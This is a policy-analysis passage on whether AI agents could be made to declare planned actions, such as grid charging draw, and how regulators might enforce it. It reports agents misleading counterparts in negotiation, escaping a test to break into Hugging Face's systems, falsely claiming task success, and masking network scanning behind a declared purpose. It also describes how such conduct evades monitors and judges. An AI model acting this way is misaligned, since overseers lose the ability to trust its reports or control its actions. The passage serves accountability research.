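Disclosure makes the two sides better off in total, because the owner no longer prices out agents with low limits. But the owner takes the whole gain, and the delivery company loses the £75 it had before. Declaring a fallback hurts the company in the same way. If the agent admits its only alternative is another yard at £1,000, the owner knows it can charge up to £1,000.

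A one-sided duty to declare limits would therefore encourage evasion. An agent allowed to pay £1,000 might declare a limit of £700. If a regulator checked the agent's instructions, the company could set the limit at £700 and tell the agent to ask the company for a higher one if the owner refused. The declaration would then be true, but it wouldn't show how much the company was willing to pay. If the rule covered only AI agents, the company could also send a human instead.

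Even when both sides must declare, each can gain by declaring falsely. If the price is set halfway between the buyer's declared limit and the seller's declared cost, the buyer saves £5 for every £10 by which it understates its limit, as long as the deal still goes through. The seller can gain in the same way by overstating its cost. If both do this, they can miss a deal that would have benefited them both.

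### What AI negotiators do with exact figures

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how true information about the other side affects AI negotiators. In one experiment, a buyer and a seller running on the same model bargained over a single item. Some pairs learned only whether a profitable deal existed, while others saw both the seller's cost and the buyer's limit.

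When GPT-5.1 agents had time for only one offer and one reply, exact figures let whichever agent made the offer take almost all the gains. The sellers' share rose from 69% to 97% when they went first and fell from 27% to 0.4% when buyers did. The charging yard case is similar.

Longer negotiations produced fairer deals for most models. Erdogan and colleagues scored each outcome as four times the product of the two shares, so an equal split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36 and no deal scores 0. In six-message negotiations, exact figures improved the average score for seven of the ten models. Grok 4.7 was an exception. Its agents reached a deal every time, up from 80%, but the average score of those deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

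Exact figures can also prevent deals when both sides use them to push for more. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, each agent named a single price. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 95% of the possible gains when they knew only how the others ranked, but 64% when they knew everyone's exact limits and costs. Grok 4.7 agents fell from 97% to 62%. With exact figures, sellers in every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers in all but one offered further below their limits, so some profitable trades failed.

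More detail helped when the deal was complicated. When two agents could exchange ten kinds of goods, knowing each other's exact preferences improved the results of nine of the ten models. Exact preferences also led to nearly the best possible total when a mediator proposed exchanges for the agents to accept or reject. A company with many needs might therefore do well to share its preferences with a trusted mediator but not with the other side.

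Erdogan and colleagues supplied the private figures themselves, so the results don't show whether agents would declare them honestly. Some agents did mislead in conversation. One GPT-5.1 agent called a counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised the agent's own share from 27% to 93%.

### Declaring a strike without declaring a price

A rule can require negotiators to declare an action that affects outsiders without making them reveal their bargaining position. Under the US National Labor Relations Act, a union must give a hospital and the federal mediation service at least ten days' written notice of a strike, including the date and time. The hospital can then postpone operations, move patients and hire temporary nurses. The union doesn't have to disclose the smallest pay rise it would accept.

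Strike notice weakens the strike by giving the hospital time to prepare, but it also puts pressure on the hospital to settle, because it may have to pay for temporary staff before anyone walks out. A union can therefore gain from giving notice even if it hopes to call off the strike.

The stated time is binding, with very little leeway. At a Minnesota clinic, nurses began a strike four hours later than their union's notice had said. In 2003 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the nurses had lost their legal protection, so the clinic could dismiss them. The union could have lawfully postponed the strike with the clinic's written agreement.

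Ten days' notice doesn't appear to be enough to protect patients fully. Gruber and Kleiner (2012) found in *Do Strikes Kill?* that deaths in hospital were 18.3% higher among patients admitted during nurses' strikes in New York State. The result doesn't show how many more would have died without notice.

### Shareholders who keep their plans vague

Large shareholders in American companies have to declare their purpose as well as their actions, and many say very little. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a public company's voting shares must generally file a Schedule 13D within five business days and disclose any plans for a merger, a sale of major assets, or changes to the board or dividends. Investors who don't seek to influence the company can usually file a shorter form.

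An investor that wants to change a company has good reasons to be vague about its plans. In *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance*, Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2008) found that share prices rose by about 7% more than expected around the time activist hedge funds disclosed their involvement. A fund that still wants to buy shares has reason to avoid causing that rise too early, and a detailed plan also helps the company's managers prepare to resist. In about half of the campaigns, the fund stated no aim more specific than addressing an undervalued share price or increasing shareholder value.

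Some investors state in their filings only that they may talk to management and that they reserve the right to change their minds. Such a statement is hard to prove false, but it can become misleading as the investor's plans become more definite. In 2015 the SEC brought cases against eight directors, officers and major shareholders who had taken steps towards buying out companies without updating their filings. It warned that such generic language isn't enough once plans have materially changed.

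Challenging a false statement of purpose usually requires evidence from inside the organisation. US merger law lets investors skip an advance filing for some share purchases if they are buying solely as an investment. The fund ValueAct relied on this exemption when it bought shares in the oil services companies Halliburton and Baker Hughes, which were planning to merge. The Justice Department used the fund's documents to argue that ValueAct had always meant to influence the merger, and in 2016 the fund paid $11 million to settle the case.

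If a rule required the fleet agent to state its general plans, the agent could write that it "may adjust charging as conditions change", and no meter reading would prove it false. A union's strike notice can't be this vague because it has to give a date and a time.

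## Could such a requirement be enforced against AI agents?

A regulator could probably enforce a duty to declare measurable actions, such as how much power an agent will draw, but not a duty to give honest reasons or follow loosely worded plans. Enforcement requires the regulator to do six things: identify whose agent acted, receive the declaration before the act, observe the act independently, decide whether the act matches the declaration, determine whether any mismatch came from changed circumstances or deceit, and penalise someone who can pay. If each step worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all six would work about 53% of the time.

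### Whose agent was it?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that AI agents had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) recounts. A principal with more to hide might not have disclosed that the agents were its own.

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 leading agents, found that most don't disclose by default that they are AI. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically, according to the index's website.

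Investigators who have identified an agent may still be unable to find its principal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three ways this can happen. Several people may share the agent's account, one agent may serve several people without recording who requested each task, or the organisation may never have linked the agent to a responsible person. Existing technology can solve all three problems, but *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that, other things equal, people who deploy AI agents prefer their agents' actions to be hard to trace.

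Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop they held in August. Each agent registers with an independent registry, which links it to a legal person and gives it a pseudonymous identifier. Like a number plate, the identifier means little by itself, but the registry can trace it to the principal if something goes wrong. A counterparty could also ask for the agent's profile, which might include its authorisation and its "intent", a high-level description of its aim. An entry such as "charge the fleet cheaply" would be far too general to test any particular action against.

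Software can also be copied, split and merged. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to track an agent's ancestry, whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that agents can't transfer and a new check whenever an agent or its underlying model changes.

Registration is more attractive if it brings a benefit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises a proposal by Werbach to give legal protections to principals who register an agent's function, responsible deployer, data access and degree of autonomy. Registration could also be a condition of access to something the agent needs.

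### Registers in the United States and Estonia

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would use access in this way. It covers agents that consumers authorise to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American users. The June text would require companies that offer such agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and would let platforms refuse access to agents from companies that don't, so nobody would have to track down an unregistered agent to stop it.

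A bill that Senator Warner introduced on 21 July 2026 would require AI agents to keep real-time records of their actions, but not to declare them in advance. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its register would cover the company that provides an agent, which usually isn't the customer the agent acts for. The register might contain unreliable information because the FTC could let companies register by self-attestation. The FTC or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration.

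Estonia's planned "agent code" would link an agent to the person it acts for. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, a person could, for example, let an agent view data but not make payments, or limit its spending. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, argues that the plan would modestly extend the country's existing system for delegating authority and would give agents no new rights.

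Critics doubt that the code would be secure. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that Cybernetica, a company that helped to design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections and called the draft incomplete and contradictory. Cybernetica's development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that agents would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to an ID card. If a code is only a number anyone can copy, a rival could send false declarations in the delivery company's name.

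No ministry approved the draft by the deadline, and the government narrowed the plan so that at first only individuals can register, with one agent each. The delivery company couldn't register its charging agent. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* that the cabinet approved the bill on 12 November.

### Receiving the declaration and observing the act

The easiest part to enforce is that declarations arrive on time. The recipient's computer can record when each one arrived and keep a signed copy, so the agent can't backdate it. Agents that declare nothing are harder to deal with. Ardur's *IDM Extension Profile v0.1*, a specification for signed forecasts of an agent's steps, requires the verdict "insufficient evidence" when a forecast is missing. An agent with something to hide might therefore declare nothing, to avoid a proven mismatch between its forecast and its actions. A mandatory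 rule needs a stricter default, such as refusing to supply power for an undeclared charging session.

Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for observing what they did. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared customer-service agents' closing messages with the actual results of simulated tasks. The agent claimed to have done the job in 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks. The share was 3% in telecoms tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result, but one such setting isn't enough to prove that checking made the difference.

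AI models that judged the conversations did not reliably identify false claims of success. Even the best judge rated a false claim as more suspicious than a true one at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to trust confident wording.

The agent's log can mislead an honest investigator as well, because other software may alter a command on its way to the program that executes it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 47,828 commands from real work sessions. The command tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. Judged from the log alone, 95.1% of failures appeared to be the AI model's fault, but the software in between had caused more than half of them.

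Observers should therefore record what reaches the charger or database as well as what the agent sent. Grid operators have meters for this, and exchanges have their own order records. For actions inside a company's own systems, or spread over many websites, there is often no independent observer.

### Comparing a plan with what happened

Plans in ordinary language are much harder to check than a declaration in megawatts, which can be subtracted from a meter reading. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three AI models write plans for household, web and programming tasks and then carry them out. They counted a plan as kept if the agent completed every checkable step in the declared order, even if it also took other actions.

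On three of the four sets of tasks, most combinations of model and task followed the plan in 22–45% of runs, and one model did so in only 12% of programming runs. In the simulated household, agents followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5–21% of those with six or seven. These agents had no reason to deceive anyone, so a rule that punished every departure from a written plan would mostly punish ordinary improvisation. Some departures are also useful. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), successful coding agents took steps outside their plan, such as running additional tests.

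People also disagree about whether an agent kept to its plan. Oota and colleagues asked two people to check 100 of the household runs. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two scored 0.35 with each other. The automatic checker agreed with them about as well, scoring 0.31 and 0.34. A fine based on such a judgement would therefore depend heavily on who made it.

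Actions in a fixed form cause fewer disputes. Yang and colleagues broke commands into their parts using the same rules as the program that receives them. In 99.98% of 32,259 cases, this let them decide whether a command had changed. Comparing the raw text was much less reliable and wrongly treated 15 of 35 equivalent pairs as different.

Ardur tries to put whole plans in a fixed form. Each forecast step names a tool, a type of action, a target and an expected effect. Suppose the charging agent forecasts four steps: read the departure times, query the price, write the schedule for depot A, and write the schedule for depot B. It then writes the schedule for B before the one for A, and corrects A's afterwards. Comparing the forecast with these actions would show one extra step, two steps with the wrong target and one more write than forecast, all of which may be harmless. Each deployer has to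 choose how much deviation to tolerate.

Nobody has yet shown that such forecasts help. Ardur plans to test them on 50 sessions in which the agent drifts from its task, and might make them part of the core protocol if they raise the detection rate by 10 percentage points. That increase would mean detecting only five more sessions, which could easily happen by chance.

### What an execution gate settles

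A gate that carries out only what the agent declared makes some of this comparison unnecessary. Oota and colleagues found that agents could also perform better when software controlled the order of their steps. One model completed 84% of the household tasks when a program assigned it each part of its plan in turn, compared with 48% when it was only shown the plan.

But a gate can only restrict an agent. It can stop the vans from drawing more than 40 megawatts, but it can't make them draw 40 if half of them are stuck in traffic.

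A gate also can't establish why the agent is acting. *AgenticOS* (2026) gives the example of an agent that declares "data analysis" while its code scans the network for weaknesses. It proposes making high-risk agents use a restricted programming language that contains only the types of action they declared. The agent then couldn't scan the network, so nobody would have to work out its aim.

Enforcing the declaration doesn't help when the declared action is itself the problem. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes being authorised to take an action from taking it for a purpose consistent with the agent's mission. A gate checks only authorisation. Ardur concedes that a malicious agent can accurately forecast every step of an attack and show no deviation.

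### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000,000 declarations a month, and 1,000 of them are strategic. Its test flags 90% of the strategic ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 20,880 flags are right, or about 4%. If the regulator fined every flagged declaration, it would fine 22 honest ones for every strategic one. For half of the flags to be right, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of honest declarations.

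The regulator can do much better by judging each company's record over the month. Suppose 1,000 companies send 1,000 declarations each, and only ten of the companies send strategic ones, 100 each. An honest company gets about 20 flags, and random variation would rarely take it above 35. A dishonest company gets about 108, with 90 from its strategic declarations and 18 from its honest ones. A threshold of 50 flags would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

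This works less well if honest errors cluster, as wind farms' errors do when a forecast is wrong all day. Suppose an honest company's errors all fall on bad days, when the test flags all of its 33 or so declarations, and each day has a 2% chance of being bad. The company still averages 20 flags a month, but two bad days take it past 50. That would happen to about 12% of honest companies, or roughly 120, compared with ten dishonest ones. The regulator should therefore count days with flags rather than flagged declarations, exclude days with a documented cause, and look at several months before accusing anyone.

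A regulator also can't use a monthly record to catch a company that tells a single, very profitable lie. To catch that, the regulator should examine the declarations from which the company stood to gain most.

To tell a change of circumstances from deceit, investigators need to know what the agent expected when it made its declaration. In earlier cases, this evidence came from InterGen's contracts and from the instructions Coscia gave his programmer. It could be easier to get from an AI agent if the rule required the company to keep each forecast the agent used and record when it was made. Investigators could also check whether similar fleets made the same error that evening.

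### Who pays

Software owns nothing, so the sanction has to fall on the principal or on whoever operates the agent on the principal's behalf. Either can prevent the next false declaration. If poor declarations cost a delivery company £30,000 a year and a £10,000 forecasting system would halve that, the company will buy the system.

The same fines give principals a reason to conceal their agents. Suppose honest registration would cost a company £10,000 a year in charges for errors, and the regulator finds one unregistered agent in twenty. The fine for not registering then has to exceed £200,000, or the company can expect to save money by hiding its agent. It's easier to deny unregistered agents access, as Warner's bill would let platforms do.

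Small fees for errors need no proof of fault, but a penalty large enough to deter deception should require evidence of what the company or its agent knew.

Liability law is unsettled when several firms are involved. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. Warner's draft bill would attribute a "pattern or practice" of violations to the agent's provider and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't allocate losses between consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authorisation. A declaration rule can avoid some of this uncertainty by naming one responsible party, such as the company that holds the grid connection. That party would then have to recover money from its suppliers by contract.

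Proposals to let agents run companies could make sanctions ineffective. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a legal form for such companies and that Delaware has proposed another, and they warn that people could use legal personhood to shift liability onto an agent. If a company has only £1,000 and the chance of proving a false declaration is one in twenty, its expected loss from lying is at most £50, so sanctions deter only lies that would gain it less than that. Such companies should have to post a bond or buy insurance before their agents' declarations count.

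### How companies would respond to a weak rule

The easiest response to such a requirement is a vague declaration. A forecast of "between 0 and 56 megawatts" is always true but useless to the network company. The rule should require a single expected figure in fixed units and charge for the error.

An agent can also respond by asking for more than it needs. If reserving capacity is free, the agent will reserve all 56 megawatts in case it needs them. Suppose each reserved megawatt costs £2, whether or not the agent uses it, and each megawatt it is short costs the company £20 in late deliveries. The agent should then reserve another megawatt only if the chance of needing it is above 10%.

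An agent can also keep amending its declaration, so that the last version is always right but comes too late for anyone to plan around. A deadline solves part of the problem. The network company can also score the figure that stood at one random moment before the deadline, at a lower rate. Because the agent doesn't know which moment will count, its best strategy is to correct the figure as soon as it learns something new. The scoring must never penalize a correction more than silence, or companies will hide bad news, as US airlines once did.

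Finally, if the rule applies only to agents that can draw more than 10 megawatts, the company might avoid it by dividing its fleet among eight agents with 7 megawatts each. The threshold should therefore apply to the combined draw of all the agents a principal controls, which is another reason to solve the identity problem first.

### Delay, cost, privacy and foreign agents

Approving every step is slow even when the checks are good. If a check wrongly blocks 2% of honest steps, only 36% of honest 50-step tasks would finish without an interruption. An article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, warns that when a control system must approve everything, teams quietly bypass it to keep things running. It recommends letting agents act freely within limits approved in advance, and reserving slower checks for actions that are irreversible, affect outsiders or depart from established behaviour.

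People also have to investigate what the software flags. At 20 minutes each, the 20,880 flags in the earlier example would take 6,960 hours a month, which is full-time work for more than 40 people. Reviewing only the companies with suspicious records would take a small fraction of that.

A declaration can reveal a company's strategy or when a private driver is at home. Ardur advises against sending forecasts to untrusted third parties. Identity can stay private too. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in China that verifies each person once and links their agents to them without showing their legal identity to every platform and counterparty. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and release it only through due process after an agent causes harm. This store would be a tempting target for hackers, so it should hold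 as little data as possible.

A declaration rule is easiest to enforce against agents outside the jurisdiction when they have to use a physical connection, a licensed venue or a large platform. The software that charges the vans could run anywhere, but the chargers are in England and the network company can limit their power supply. A trading venue can similarly require a local member to answer for each order. An agent that only sends messages or moves cryptocurrency may depend on nothing the regulator controls. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that strict limits on agents' access to payment systems could drive them to less regulated ones.

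### A rule for charging vehicles on a local grid

Vehicle charging meets most of these conditions. The rule sketched here would apply to any company whose chargers on one local network could together draw more than 1 megawatt. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Choice | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| What the agent declares | The average draw it expects in each half hour and a maximum, both in megawatts, but no reasons |
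| To whom | The local network company, which doesn't trade power and keeps each fleet's figures confidential |
| How long before | By 11:00 the day before, with revisions until one hour before the half hour |
| Does it bind? | The final maximum does, and the chargers enforce it unless the network company approves more. The expected figure doesn't |
| How the network company checks | With its own meters, and by comparing each fleet's errors over one month and over three |
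| What follows a deviation | A charge of £1 times the square of the error in megawatts. A monthly net error above 3% of capacity triggers an inspection of the agent's stored forecasts. A proven false declaration costs up to £50,000 |

The agent also pays £2 for each megawatt of its final maximum, and a quarter of the usual error charge on the figure in force at one random earlier moment. A company that declares nothing gets 1 megawatt. The charge itself allows for small errors, since an error of 1 megawatt costs £1 and an error of 10 costs £100. The network company returns the money to all fleets in proportion to their capacity, so an honest company with average errors loses little.

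Suppose the agent declares an expected 35 megawatts and a maximum of 50 for the half hour from 18:00. At 16:30 a motorway closes, and the agent revises the figures to 28 and 45. The vans draw 25. If the random moment fell before the closure, the company pays £9 for the final error, £90 for the maximum and £25 for the earlier error, a total of £124. Without the revision it would have paid £225. Because the company saves money when the agent reports the change, nobody has to decide whether the closure was a good excuse.

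The rule is weaker against a company that can profit elsewhere from a false figure. Suppose the network company pays the fleet's batteries £10 more for every megawatt of demand the network company expects. As in the earlier example, the agent can then make about £25, after charges, by overstating its figure by 5 megawatts. If it does this in six half hours each evening, the overstatement averages 1.1% of the 56-megawatt capacity over the whole day, well within the 3% limit.

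The network company could detect the bias by looking only at the hours when the batteries earn money. If honest errors are typically 13 megawatts and last all evening, the average error over 30 evenings would vary by about 2.4 megawatts by chance, and roughly one honest fleet in fifty would look as biased as this one. After three months the variation falls to 1.4 megawatts, and a bias of 5 megawatts would be hard to explain as honest error. By then the batteries' owner would have gained about £13,500, so a £50,000 penalty is enough to offset the gain if the network company can prove at least 27% of such cases. It would be even simpler not to base payments to the batteries on a forecast that their owner supplies.

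An agent that charges at six to strain the network does not break this rule if it declares the charging accurately. The network company could discourage this by raising the price of power at six, whatever the agent's reason for using it.
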